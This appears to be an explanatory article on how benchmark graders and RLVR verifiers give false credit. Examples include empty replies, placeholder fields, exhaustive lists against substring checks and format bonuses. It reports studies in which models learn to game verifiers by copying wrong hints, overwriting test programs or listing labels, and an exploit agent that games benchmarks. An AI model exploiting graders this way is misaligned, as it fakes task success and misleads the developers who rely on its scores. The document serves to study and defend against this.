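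Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, describe a random choice as the standard fallback for multiple-choice benchmarks. With this fallback, an agent that submits nothing scores an average of 10% on questions with ten options, or 25% with four. The random choice also adds noise to the score.

Another possible fallback is to look for any capital letter that stands alone. With options A to J, this can mistake English words for answers. The refusal "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" contains the letter I twice, so the grader would record option I and mark the refusal correct whenever I is the correct option. "A" at the beginning of a sentence can cause the same problem.

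Nowak and colleagues mark every option with a dash instead of a letter, ask for the full text of the answer, and use a second model to find the most similar option. If their regexes fail, they take the last sentence of the response, which they say is rarely necessary. Matching by similarity tolerates paraphrases, but it will also match an irrelevant sentence to some option unless the evaluator sets a minimum similarity.

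They also dropped the letters because models could exploit the position of the correct option. They tested this with questions and options made of random words, on which a model without clues should score 25%. When they put the correct option in the same position in the solved examples and the test, some models scored over 95% by following the pattern. When dashes replaced the letters and models had to answer with the option's full text, median accuracy fell sharply, and several models scored close to chance.

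### Checks that pass on an empty list

Some graders extract several values and check each one. In Python, the check for the parcel's date might be:

```python
all(date == "2026-03-12" for date in dates)
```

If the extractor finds no dates, `dates` is an empty list and the check returns `True`. Logicians call such a statement vacuously true, because no item in the list contradicts it. The programmer probably meant to test that the agent gave the right date, but the code tests only that the agent gave no wrong date.

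Other checks can make the same error and accept an empty answer. A program that compares two lists item by item may stop at the end of the shorter one, so an empty list matches any reference. A grader that checks whether the answer is a subset of the reference accepts an empty set, because the empty set is a subset of every set. A grader that checks whether the answer occurs in the reference, rather than the reference in the answer, accepts an empty string, because an empty string occurs in every string.

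A metric can also be undefined for an empty answer. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (Kartáč, Lango and Dušek, 2026) includes a task in which a travel assistant must say which restaurants are open at a given time. The main metric for the task is precision, the share of the named restaurants that really are open. If the assistant names none, precision is zero divided by zero, and whoever writes the code has to choose a value. Choosing 1 would give full marks for an empty answer.

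There seems to be no published case of this bug inflating an agent benchmark's scores. The bug is easy to prevent by checking the number of items first. The grader should still accept an empty list when the reference is also empty, for example when no restaurant is open.

### Language models as extractors

A language model can extract answers that simple patterns would miss. Kartáč and colleagues needed one because they wanted their assistant to talk as it would to a customer, without putting its answers in boxes or fixed phrases. In one reply, the assistant says that the last train before sunset (9:20pm) departs at 7:59pm and arrives at 9:27pm. The question was about the departure time, so a rule that takes the last time in the reply would wrongly return 9:27pm. Their extractor, a Qwen 3 model with 30 billion parameters, returned 19:59.

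They wrote a separate prompt for each kind of answer and had the extractor return JSON. They then checked 5,760 extractions by hand and found accuracy between about 95% and 99%, depending on the task. Two people annotated 160 of the extractions and agreed with a kappa of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The accuracy figure is the evidence that the extractor works, since the kappa shows only that people could judge the extractions consistently.

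Accuracy also varied with the model under test, from 93.5% on replies by Gemini 2.5 Flash to 98.6% on replies by Command A. A difference of five points could matter in a close ranking. Kartáč and colleagues therefore corrected their results with a method called prediction-powered inference, which in its simplest form is

corrected score = automatic score on all replies + (human score − automatic score on the checked replies)

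Suppose the program gives an overall score of 70%, but on the sample that people checked, it gives 71% and they give 74%. Adding the 3-point difference to the overall score gives a corrected score of 73%. This removes the average bias but doesn't fix individual extraction errors, so it is better suited to comparing models than to grading a single answer.

A language model tends to recover more right answers than a regex, but also to accept somewhat more wrong ones. *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared a language model with the rule that takes the last number, using human judgments of 400 responses. The model had higher recall, and the rule had slightly higher precision.

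A model that extracts answers may also improve them. In *LogicSkills*, GPT-4o "cleans and normalizes" the responses before a program checks them, and formulas that don't match the reference exactly are then parsed and repaired. Rabern and colleagues put extraction accuracy at 98% to 99%. Most of the cleaning is harmless, such as replacing `&` with `∧`, and a strict parser would have failed many answers over such differences.

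Repairing brackets is riskier, because deciding how far the "all" reaches is part of the skill under test. The correct formula for "All raths are uffish" is `∀x (Fx → Gx)`, meaning that anything that is a rath is uffish. Suppose a model writes `∀x Fx → Gx)`, with one bracket missing. An extractor that can recognise this type of exercise could put the bracket in the right place, and the model would then get credit for work partly done by GPT-4o. Rabern and colleagues still found wrong formulas with faulty brackets after extraction, so GPT-4o evidently didn't repair everything. An overall accuracy of 98% doesn't show whether the remaining errors favour the agent, as repairs of this kind would.

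An evaluator can limit the risk by asking the extractor to copy the answer word for word, and by withholding the question and the reference when the answer is clear without them. A program can then confirm that the copied text occurs in the response, and ordinary code can do any conversion afterwards, such as from 7:59pm to 19:59. For some tasks the extractor needs the question, since a reply like the train one makes sense only to a reader who knows that the question was about departure, but it can still do without the reference.

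## Empty, hedged and exhaustive answers that earn credit

An agent that cannot do a task can still submit nothing, name several possible answers, or print everything it has found. Some graders give credit for each of these. Evaluators can measure how much credit an agent can earn without any ability by running a trivial agent, which is a program that submits nothing, a constant or a dump of data.

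### Doing nothing on τ-bench

τ-bench tests agents as customer-service staff for an airline and a retailer. The agent receives the company's rules, talks to a customer, and can look up or change records in a database. At the end, the grader compares the database with the state it should be in. For some tasks, it also checks that the agent's replies contain certain text.

Some customers ask for things that the rules forbid. In one task, a customer wants to cancel a non-refundable ticket and get a refund. A competent agent looks up the ticket, sees the restriction and refuses, so the database should end up unchanged. Because the task also has no required text, an agent that stops immediately, without looking up the ticket, passes too.

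For *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues ran an agent that did nothing. It passed 6.0% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, where an agent based on GPT-4o had scored 35%.

This doesn't mean the GPT-4o agent had no ability, because it could fail an impossible task by changing the database when it shouldn't, for example by granting the refund, and the do-nothing agent can't make that mistake. If the GPT-4o agent handled 90% of the impossible tasks correctly, those alone would give it about 34 points, so it would have solved only about 1% of the other tasks. If it handled half of the impossible tasks correctly, it would have solved about 26% of the others. A score of 35% fits both cases, which is a good reason to report the two groups of tasks separately.

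τ-bench also reports pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of *k* attempts. A real agent's score tends to fall as *k* grows, because it sometimes makes mistakes. The do-nothing agent behaves the same way every time and stays at 38% for any *k*, so its lead would tend to grow on the very measure meant to reward reliability.

A stricter grader could require either that the agent's log show a ticket lookup or that the reply mention the restriction. Either check would deny credit to the do-nothing agent. Checking the reply might penalize a competent agent for unusual wording, so the log is the safer evidence.

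### Empty replies on WebArena

*WebArena* (2023) tests agents on self-hosted websites, including shops and discussion forums. Some of its tasks are deliberately impossible because the site lacks the necessary information or function, or because the user lacks permission. The reference answer for these tasks is "N/A", and the agent should give an equivalent reply. The benchmark uses a version of GPT-4 to judge whether two texts mean the same thing.

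Zhu and colleagues found that the judge accepted an empty reply as equivalent to "N/A". An agent that did nothing passed 4.4% of the tasks, or about 36 of 812.

The judge wrongly accepted an empty reply as equivalent to "N/A". An agent that replies "N/A" claims that the task can't be done, while an empty reply could equally result from a crash, a timeout or an agent that never started. The mistake is understandable, since neither text gives an answer, but a plain string comparison, though less flexible than the judge, would have rejected the empty reply.

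An evaluator can reject empty replies before calling the judge, but an agent that always replies "N/A" would still pass the impossible tasks. It would also pass the impossible tasks in *LoWAgent* (2026), a multilingual test of web agents, because the test requires "N/A" for them. *LoWAgent*'s scores are easier to interpret next to that agent's score.

Benchmark developers rarely publish a trivial agent's results as a baseline. Of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed, only GAIA reported anything close, which was results from a search engine.

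The Berkeley exploit agent, which scored about 100% on six of eight benchmarks according to Buntz, had to find weaknesses in the testing software. A do-nothing agent can earn credit without finding any, so an ordinary agent that crashes or gives up can accidentally earn the same credit.

### Placeholders that satisfy a schema

A schema can rule out an empty reply by requiring certain fields, but it can't easily rule out fields with nothing useful in them. The schema's author could add rules against the values in the parcel task's placeholder answer, `unknown` and two empty strings, but each rule leaves another placeholder available:

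| Rule added to the parcel schema | Rejects | Still accepts |
|---|---|---|
| `evidence` must have at least one character | an empty string | `-` or `N/A` |
| `evidence` must be `shipments/` followed by digits | `N/A` | `shipments/0` |
| `delivery_date` must match an anchored date pattern | an empty string | `0000-00-00` |
| `delivery_date` must be a real date, with format checks on | `0000-00-00` | `1900-01-01` |
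| `unknown` is no longer an allowed carrier | `unknown` | `DHL`, as a guess |

Stricter rules also make placeholders harder to recognise. Readers will notice an empty string, and most would question a delivery date in 1900. But if a field accepts only carrier names, constrained decoding forces a model that would have written `unknown` to name a carrier, and nobody can tell from the output that `DHL` was a guess.

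Even a grader that compares content can give credit for placeholders if it scores each field separately. Suppose an agent must extract ten values from a form, and six of them are null in the reference because the form leaves them blank. An agent that returns ten nulls would score 60%. Also reporting the score on just the four fields filled in on the form would show that the agent extracted nothing.

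### Listing every answer

Substring matching checks only whether the reference answer appears anywhere in the output, so an agent can add any number of other answers without losing credit.

If *n* values are equally likely, one guess is right with probability 1/*n*, and a list of *k* different values passes with probability *k/n*. A parcel agent that knows only that the delivery was in March 2026 would score about 3% with one guess, 32% with a list of ten dates, and 100% with all 31, even though the full list would tell the customer nothing new.

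When the reference is short, the agent may not even need a list. In τ-bench, the required text can be just "4". A reply with ten random digits would contain a 4 about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and one that quotes a few prices and flight numbers could easily include a 4 by chance. Zhu and colleagues credit τ-bench for using minimal expressions as references because these tolerate different wordings. This tolerance comes with a higher risk of accidental matches.

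The same team ran an agent that printed all the data it had. It scored 40% on the airline tasks, and they list this figure as the overestimate caused by letting agents list every possible answer. Most of it has another cause. Printing data doesn't change the database, so the data-dumping agent passes every task that the do-nothing agent passes. Listing adds only the tasks for which the required text appears word for word in the database:

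| | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Passed by doing nothing | 38% | 6.0% |
| Added by printing all the data | 2% | 3.6% |
| **Total** | **40%** | **9.6%** |

If τ-bench's developers fixed only the substring check, an agent that dumps data would still score 38% on the airline tasks, down from 40%. On the retail tasks, dumping data accounts for more than a third of the agent's score.

Zhu and colleagues describe the same weakness in WebArena, where an agent could copy out a website's content. It would still have to reach the right page, which is part of the task, but it could skip reading the page and choosing an answer. Copying wouldn't help when the answer requires a calculation and doesn't appear on the site.

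Neither benchmark's substring check accounts for negation, so an answer that rules out the right value would pass.

An agent's actions can also be exhaustive. If a user asks an agent to delete one of five draft posts and it deletes all five, a grader that checks only whether the right draft is gone would pass the agent. Zhu and colleagues found that WebArena and OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a desktop computer, checked only the parts of the final state that the task concerned. τ-bench compares the whole database, so it would catch unwanted changes there. For tasks where only certain things should change, *LoWAgent* also checks that the agent changed nothing else.

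The most direct way to stop listing in a written answer is a schema that accepts only one value. If the grader has to accept lists, it can divide the credit by the number of items. A list of *k* equally likely values then has an expected score of

(k / n) × (1 / k) = 1 / n

which is the same as for one guess. If some values are more likely than others, the best single guess scores at least as well as any list, because the average probability of the listed values can't exceed the highest one.

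### Hedged and vague answers

In a hedged answer, the agent commits to less than the question requires. The two-date output offers a choice of days, and "around the middle of March" gives only a range. An agent that writes "12 March, though the records may be incomplete" has still chosen one date, so a grader can mark that date and treat the caveat separately.

*LoWAgent* tries to block hedging by requiring an answer to contain an expected value and no alternative that the task's author has excluded. If the parcel task excludes 21 March, the two-date output fails. But "12 or 13 March" would pass unless the author had also thought to exclude 13 March.

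Exclusions can also deny credit to correct answers. "It arrived on 12 March, not on 21 March as the invoice says" is correct and helpful, but it would fail a check that excludes 21 March. It would also fail a rule that allows only one date anywhere in the reply. A schema with an anchored date pattern avoids this problem, because the agent has to put one date in `delivery_date` and can explain the discrepancy in another field.

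A language model used as a judge can accept an answer that never states the requested value. One WebArena task asks for the total time needed to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The reference answer is 63 minutes. Zhu and colleagues report that the judge marked an agent correct for answering that the walk takes 45 minutes and the drive 8. The agent never gave a total, and its two figures add up to 53 minutes. If the agent had been required to return one whole number, it would have had to add them, and an ordinary program would have compared 53 with 63.

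Zhu and colleagues estimate that such problems raise agents' scores on WebArena by 1.4 to 5.2 percentage points. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a blog post about the same research, gives a range of 1.6 to 5.2. In the paper's main text, Zhu and colleagues criticise WebArena for not validating its judge, but in their detailed assessment they credit it with having measured the judge's accuracy. Even an accurate judge can be unreliable on particular kinds of answer, so an evaluator should test it on empty, vague and two-sided replies as well as ordinary ones.

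### When a guess pays

Whether an agent gains by guessing depends on how the grader treats wrong answers and abstentions. Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −*L*. An agent that is right with probability *p* has an expected score of

p − L(1 − p)

This is greater than zero, and therefore better than abstaining, when

p > L / (1 + L)

| Penalty for a wrong answer (*L*) | Answering pays above a confidence of |
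|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

Most benchmarks that count only right answers are in the first row, where even a very unlikely guess has a higher expected score than an abstention. A random guess among *n* equally likely answers scores zero on average when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1/(*n* − 1), which is 0.5 for three carriers.

The penalty doesn't discourage listing if the grader still uses substring matching, because a list of all possible answers always contains the right one and the agent never incurs the penalty.

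The calculation changes when some tasks have no answer and the grader gives a point for recognising them. Let *q* be the chance that the task is impossible, and assume that abstaining on a possible task still scores zero. Abstaining then has an expected score of *q*, so answering pays only when

p > (q + L) / (1 + L)

With no penalty, the agent should answer if its chance of being right is higher than the chance that the task is impossible. With a penalty of 1 and a 20% chance that the task is impossible, it should answer only if it is more than 60% confident.

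These thresholds assume that the agent knows the scoring rule and can estimate its own confidence. Ahmed and colleagues tested less exact instructions by giving GPT-OSS-20B the same mathematics questions under prompts that praised either caution or confident brevity, with 24 runs per condition. Hedged answers rose from 4.2% with the confident prompt to between 12.5% and 16.7% with the cautious one, while confident wrong answers fell from eight to four. Accuracy was the same at medium reasoning effort. At high effort, it was 79.2% with the cautious prompt and 66.7% with the confident one, a difference of only three answers.

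Their measure of confident errors is easy to game. It counts a wrong answer only if the reply contains no refusal and no word such as "might" or "probably", while the accuracy check ignores such words. A model that added "probably" to every reply would reduce its confident errors to zero without losing any accuracy, though it would do worse on a separate check that each reply contains only the answer.

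### Format without substance in GPT-OSS-20B

The same study shows how misleading a format score can be. Its code-repair task had 19 short snippets per condition, in Python, JavaScript, Java or Go. At high reasoning effort, these were the changes when the prompt read like an exam instead of everyday work:

| Check | Change in pass rate | Approximate number of items |
|---|---|---|
| Format: one fenced block and nothing else | +26 points | 5 |
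| Content: required code patterns present | 0 | 0 |
| Both | +5 points | 1 |

A format-only grader would have recorded a large improvement, but at medium effort the share of answers that passed both checks didn't change. The content check looks for patterns such as an import or a function signature and never runs the code, so a repair could pass it and still not work.

Ahmed and colleagues calculate a "Spec-Gaming Score" for this task as one minus the share of answers that pass both checks, so it counts every failure as gaming, including an honest but unsuccessful repair with a sentence outside the block. The separate format and content results are more informative.

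Another task asked the model for DOIs, the identifiers that publishers assign to academic papers. The strict prompt required exactly three, with no expressions of doubt. The lenient prompt allowed up to three, or none if the model said it was uncertain. Each condition had 20 items.

Under the lenient rules, the model scored 100%, but about three quarters of its outputs contained a statement of uncertainty and no DOI. Under the strict rules, 35% of outputs at medium effort and 25% at high effort had exactly three DOIs. The program checked only whether a string looked like a DOI, so an output with three invented DOIs could count as a success.

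Ahmed and colleagues treat the abstentions as another form of specification gaming. That seems harsh, since the prompt allowed them and the model had no search tool to check references. An honest model might well have abstained. The problem is the single score of 100%, which could lead readers to believe that the model reliably provides references. Reporting the share of outputs with at least one DOI, and the share of those DOIs that are real, would avoid this.

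The study covers one model without tools, and its samples are small. It shows that format and content can diverge, but not how often they do in agents that can search for information or run their code.

### A way to say "not found"

Some tasks have no answer, for example because a parcel is missing from the records. If an evaluator responded to a do-nothing agent scoring 38% by failing every answer without content, honest agents would be penalised on these tasks. A schema with no way to report that an answer doesn't exist would force them to guess.

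The revised WebArena handles this with its status field. Besides `SUCCESS`, ServiceNow lists codes for a missing item, a lack of permission, an action the site doesn't support, and invalid input. In its example of a failed search, the agent reports `NOT_FOUND_ERROR`, sets the results to null, and explains that it checked all five pages. An empty reply isn't valid under this schema, so the grader can tell an agent that reports a missing product from one that submits nothing.

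If the grader requires the right code, an agent also has to identify why a task is impossible. An agent that always reports `NOT_FOUND_ERROR` would fail tasks where the real problem is permission. Another code, `UNKNOWN_ERROR`, covers cases such as a website that doesn't load, and helps evaluators separate faults in the test from failures by the agent.

The explanation doesn't affect the score, so an agent could claim to have checked five pages after opening one. The benchmark's log of network traffic could expose this, but only if the evaluator compares the log with the explanation.

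The status field also prevents some false credit when the agent's task is to open a particular page. ServiceNow's *v1.0.0*, which documents the changes from WebArena, describes an agent that runs out of steps while it happens to be on the right page. Without a status, the grader would pass it. The agent must also state whether it was navigating, retrieving information or changing data. Otherwise, an agent that tried to retrieve a value and failed could pass a navigation task by ending on the right page. This requirement is more debatable, since a user who wanted to see the page would have it on the screen.

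The parcel schema could offer the same choice:

```json
{
  "anyOf": [
    {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "status": { "const": "found" },
        "carrier": { "enum": ["DHL", "FedEx", "UPS"] },
        "delivery_date": {
          "type": "string",
          "pattern": "^[0-9]{4}-[0-9]{2}-[0-9]{2}$"
        },
        "evidence": {
          "type": "string",
          "pattern": "^shipments/[0-9]+$"
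        }
      },
      "required": ["status", "carrier", "delivery_date", "evidence"],
      "additionalProperties": false
    },
    {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "status": { "enum": ["not_found", "permission_denied"] }
      },
      "required": ["status"],
      "additionalProperties": false
    }
  ]
}
```

An agent that found the delivery must give all three details, and one that found nothing gives only the reason. The schema rejects the original placeholders and the two-date output, but it still accepts the wrong date and would accept a made-up record number. It also has no place for a partial result, so an agent that found the date but not the carrier would have to guess the carrier or discard the date. Allowing null for the carrier would solve that, but the schema would then accept an incomplete answer.

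An abstention field makes it easy to write an agent that always submits `{"status": "not_found"}`. Its score equals the share of tasks for which that is the right answer. An evaluator could pair each impossible task with a possible one, such as the same refund request for a non-refundable ticket and a refundable one, and give credit only when the agent handles both correctly. An agent that always abstains would then score zero, as would an agent that does nothing.

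### Corrections since 2025

ServiceNow explains that the revision of WebArena also dropped the language-model judge. Researchers have started using the corrected benchmark. *Web$hell* (2026), which tests a new way for agents to use the web, reports results from its deterministic grader on 789 of the 812 tasks. The other 23 needed a copy of Wikipedia that the team couldn't download.

*WebArena Verified* reports about 11% fewer false negatives (right answers marked wrong) for its baseline agent. This figure doesn't measure how much false credit for empty or exhaustive answers the revision removed.

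The older checks are also still in use. *WebChoreArena* follows WebArena's original protocol. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) reports a human review of all 165 tasks in WebArena-Lite, a subset of the original benchmark. The review found that string matching, output formatting and incomplete state checks can change a score without any change in what the agent achieved. A score described only as a "WebArena" result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version and grader produced it.

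The 38% figure is for the version of τ-bench that Zhu and colleagues assessed in 2025, and they warn that later versions may give different results. Anyone using a newer version can check by running the do-nothing agent on it, which costs almost nothing because the agent never calls a model.

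## Format checks as training rewards

If evaluators use a grader only to measure an agent, and it wrongly accepts one answer in a hundred, the score is off by about one percentage point. If developers use the same grader to train a model, each wrong answer it accepts becomes more likely the next time. Such answers can eventually make up most of what the model writes.

### From reward to update

This kind of training is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts problems with known solutions, and a verifier, which is any program or model that checks whether an answer passes, gives each answer a reward, usually 1 or 0. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward answers more probable.

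Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of verifier errors and give the formula at the centre of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common algorithm for this. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and each answer *i* gets an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + ε)

Here *rᵢ* is the answer's reward, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative advantage, in proportion to the advantage. If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect.

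Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes more weight. If the verifier accepts four answers out of eight, each of the four gets an advantage of +1. If it accepts only one, that answer gets +2.65.

Suppose 1% of a model's answers contain a trick that gets a wrong answer past the verifier. About 8% of groups of eight answers will then include the trick. On an easy problem, where the other seven answers are right, all eight earn the same reward and the group doesn't change the model. On a problem too hard for the model, the answer with the trick is the only one that passes, so it gets the largest advantage the formula allows. The model therefore learns the trick mostly from problems it can't solve.

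### A format bonus or a format gate

Developers can include format checks in a training reward in two ways. An additive format reward gives every well-formed output a small bonus, whatever its content, on top of any reward for a right answer. A format gate gives a malformed output zero and scores a well-formed one only on its answer.

Suppose a model writes eight answers to a hard problem. All eight are wrong, and four of them are well-formed. With a format bonus of 0.1, the mean reward is 0.05 and the standard deviation is also 0.05, so the advantages are +1 and −1. This table compares them with two other cases, ignoring ε:

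| Reward | Four answers | Other four | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format bonus, all eight wrong | 0.1 (well-formed) | 0 (malformed) | +1 and −1 |
| No format reward, four right | 1 (right) | 0 (wrong) | +1 and −1 |
| Format gate, all eight wrong | 0 (well-formed) | 0 (malformed) | 0 for all |

The format bonus is a tenth of the reward for a right answer, but it affects the model just as much. Reducing the bonus to 0.01 would change almost nothing, because the standard deviation of the group's rewards would shrink too. Under the gate, the group produces no update.

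The bonus matters much less when the group contains a right answer. Suppose one of the four well-formed answers is right:

| Answer | Number | Reward with bonus | Advantage | Reward with gate | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and well-formed | 1 | 1.1 | +2.62 | 1 | +2.65 |
| Wrong but well-formed | 3 | 0.1 | −0.21 | 0 | −0.38 |
| Malformed | 4 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 | −0.38 |

Now even the well-formed wrong answers become less likely, and the two schemes have similar effects. The bonus therefore dominates more often on harder problems. If a model solves a problem on 5% of its attempts, about 66% of groups of eight attempts will contain no right answer. If it solves the problem on 50% of its attempts, fewer than 0.5% of groups will contain no right answer.

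In the parcel task, an agent that submits `unknown` and two empty strings always gets the format bonus. An agent that searches the records might find the answer, but it also has more chances to run out of tokens or break the format. If it rarely finds the answer, the format bonus favours the placeholders. Once all eight answers in every group are placeholders, they earn the same reward, so the advantages are zero and training can't correct this behaviour until the agent happens to submit a different answer.

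A gate doesn't reward placeholders, but it has two drawbacks. It gives a right answer in a code fence the same zero as a refusal, so training makes that answer less likely whenever another answer in the group passes. And if the model never produces valid output, the gate gives it nothing to learn from. A bonus helps then, and developers can remove it once the model follows the format reliably. They can also teach the format from examples before reinforcement learning begins.

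The calculation also depends on the algorithm. Gupta and Joshi mention a variant called Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With that variant, the bonus would produce advantages of ±0.05, compared with ±0.5 when four answers are right, so it would keep its intended size relative to the reward for a right answer.

### Two agents with format checks in their reward

Zou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *VideoBrain*, combined a gate with a bonus. They trained a model with eight billion parameters to answer questions about long videos. It starts with 16 frames and can call two tools to fetch more. The reward is

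R = G × (0.05 + accuracy + behaviour)

where *G* is 1 if the output passes the format checks and 0 otherwise. The checks require properly paired tags with something inside them, and tool calls in valid JSON with no duplicates. Accuracy is a score from 0 to 1, which another language model assigns. The behaviour term pays up to 0.5 for using the tools only when a question needs them.

Zou and colleagues wanted the gate to penalize unstable outputs, such as endlessly repeated tags. But the 0.05 also rewards well-formed outputs when their answers are wrong. If all eight answers are wrong, four are well-formed, and the behaviour term is zero, the well-formed answers still get an advantage of +1 and the other four get −1.

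The behaviour term can have a similar effect. On questions that need more frames, it gives 0.2 for a tool call even when the answer is wrong. If eight well-formed answers are all wrong and four of them used a tool, those four get +1. Zou and colleagues intended this, because the model would otherwise have little reason to explore on hard questions, but it also means the model can get credit for a useless tool call. On easy questions, only a right answer without tools gets the behaviour reward.

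When Zou and colleagues removed the format check, accuracy on LVBench, a test with videos of 30 to 140 minutes, fell from 41.3% to 39.7%, and the average number of frames rose from 21.6 to 23.3. Accuracy on questions about timing fell from 47.7% to 41.5%, but accuracy on reasoning questions rose from 34.7% to 39.0%. They give no measure of variation between runs, so the overall difference of 1.6 points could be chance. They also didn't compare their design with a pure gate or a pure bonus.

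*A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues, 2026) uses an additive reward to train a small model to diagnose drift in another agent. An agent drifts when it loses sight of its task, for example because it read a malicious instruction in an email. The model examines the agent's steps one at a time, working backwards. It has five roles, such as classifying a step or deciding whether to call a human, and in each role it answers with a block of reasoning followed by a JSON object with fixed keys.

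The reward is a weighted sum of nine scores. Eight come from structural checks, such as schema and length, and the ninth comes from a language model that judges the content. El Hamraoui and colleagues chose GRPO partly because its signal stays useful even when every answer is bad early in training. But if the judge gives a group of eight answers the same low score, the signal comes only from differences in the structural checks. Giving those checks small weights doesn't weaken the signal, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

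According to El Hamraoui and colleagues, the trained model follows the schema reliably and writes appropriate content for each role. A design like this still depends on the judge to distinguish a sound diagnosis from one that is only well formatted. If the judge also gave credit for formatting, the model would be rewarded for it twice, so the judge's instructions should restrict scoring to content.

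### When the verifier checks part of the answer

A strict format check gives no protection if the check that follows it is weak. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) built a task to show this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. Each prompt gives six digits and a table with a two-digit replacement for each, so the right answer has 12 digits. An output scores zero unless it has exactly one line beginning "Final answer:", that line comes last, and it contains 12 digits, all of them 1 or 2.

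If the format is right, the verifier compares only the answer's last two digits with the solution's. Every prompt includes a 12-digit hint that has the correct last two digits but an error in the first ten. A model that copies the hint gets full reward for a wrong answer.

The team used a model with half a billion parameters. They first fine-tuned it on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and answers with a wrong final digit, and then trained it with GRPO for 20 rounds of 16 answers each. The table shows averages over five runs on prompts that the model had not seen:

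| | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the verifier | 69.5% | 99.4% |
| Right | 30.5% | 2.2% |
| Wrong share of accepted answers | 56.2% | 97.8% |

Judged by the reward alone, the result was nearly perfect. A second starting mixture gave a similar outcome. Acceptance rose from 80.5% to 98.8%, while correctness fell from 31.2% to 0.5%.

Right answers and copied hints earned the same reward, so it isn't obvious why the hints won. Moya and colleagues derive a condition for when accepted errors gain ground on right answers. Let **g**, **h** and **n** be the average directions in which the parameters would have to move to make right answers, accepted errors and rejected answers more likely. Let *q* be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The errors gain ground when

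(**h** − **g**) · (**g** − **n**) + q ‖**h** − **g**‖² > 0

The first term is positive when moving away from rejected answers and towards right ones also favours accepted errors over right answers. When it is negative, it protects the right answers. The second term is never negative. It grows with *q* because common errors account for more of each update, so an already frequent error can reinforce itself.

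In simulations with a much simpler learner, the change in correctness depended on what share of accepted answers were wrong at the start. At 10%, both reward and correctness rose. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. The derivation assumes very small, exact updates and a verifier that never rejects a right answer, so it explains the language-model result only approximately.

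This experiment shows how training amplifies an error that the model already makes. It gives little evidence of whether a model would discover the error by itself, because the team had taught the model to copy hints. Gupta and Joshi describe a study relevant to that question, in which models could cheat by overwriting the program that tested them. Two of eight models learned to do so through reinforcement learning alone. After fine-tuning on a set of examples in which only 1.2% contained cheating, two of six did, and their real performance collapsed.

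*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), which Gupta and Joshi also cover, describes a case closer to ordinary training. The model must infer a general rule from labelled examples, but the verifier checks only whether its answer labels each example correctly. Trained models often skipped the rule and listed the labels, one of them on up to 74% of the hard tasks. In the study's own training run, the reward and the real quality of the answers began to diverge after about 250 steps. A second verifier, designed to close this loophole, kept the two close together. Listing the labels resembles giving exhaustive answers to pass a substring check, but here the models learned to do it in training.

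Moya and colleagues also prove that nobody can detect such a problem from the training records alone. The records contain prompts, answers and rewards, which would look the same whether the accepted answers were right or wrong, so somebody has to audit some answers independently. When the team added a correction based on such audits, 97.2% of answers were right after training. Auditing only a quarter of the accepted answers still gave 95.2%. The audits in this experiment were always accurate, but human audits of complex tasks wouldn't be.

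### Random errors and errors a model can learn

Some verifier errors do little harm. Suppose a verifier gives credit to a share *a* of wrong answers and rejects a share *b* of right ones, entirely at random. On average, a right answer then earns more than a wrong one by

J = 1 − a − b

In the theoretical analysis Gupta and Joshi describe, the model learns at a speed proportional to *J*. It learns nothing useful when *J* is zero and gets worse when *J* is negative.

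Experiments broadly agree with the theory. In one, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, so *J* was 0.2. A Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without the flips. There are exceptions, such as a Llama model that collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, although the theory predicts slow learning in that case.

When Ray asked small models for JSON in the prompt, 61% of the right answers and 62% of the wrong ones were schema-valid. By the same formula, a reward for validity alone would have had a *J* of about −0.01, so it would have carried practically no information about which answers were right on those problems.

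The formula assumes that the verifier's errors are random, but a format check's errors aren't. A model can learn to produce a valid object every time, just as it can learn any other feature that a verifier accepts. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether the errors are random matters more than how often they occur.

Egashira and colleagues planted errors in a verifier for arithmetic problems. When the verifier accepted any answer that contained the word "python", accuracy after training was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean verifier. When it accepted answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time didn't cause this kind of harm, because the model gained too little from it. The damage also depended on how often the model used the trigger before training. A format bonus has both risk factors, because valid output earns it every time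 and most models already produce valid JSON fairly often.

Models also adapt to verifiers that reject right answers. Gupta and Joshi mention models that learned to answer in Chinese because the verifier rejected answers in English, and others that began adding `\boxed{}` to satisfy an answer parser. Adding `\boxed{}` is harmless and is what a format gate is meant to achieve, but answers in Chinese would be useless to most English-speaking users.

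### Rules and models as verifiers

The choice between rule-based and model-based verifiers looks different in training than in evaluation. In the mathematics tests in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, rule-based verifiers almost never accepted a wrong answer but rejected some right ones. They rejected more right answers from stronger models, which solve problems whose answers can take more complicated forms. Model-based verifiers accepted many of the right answers that the rules had rejected.

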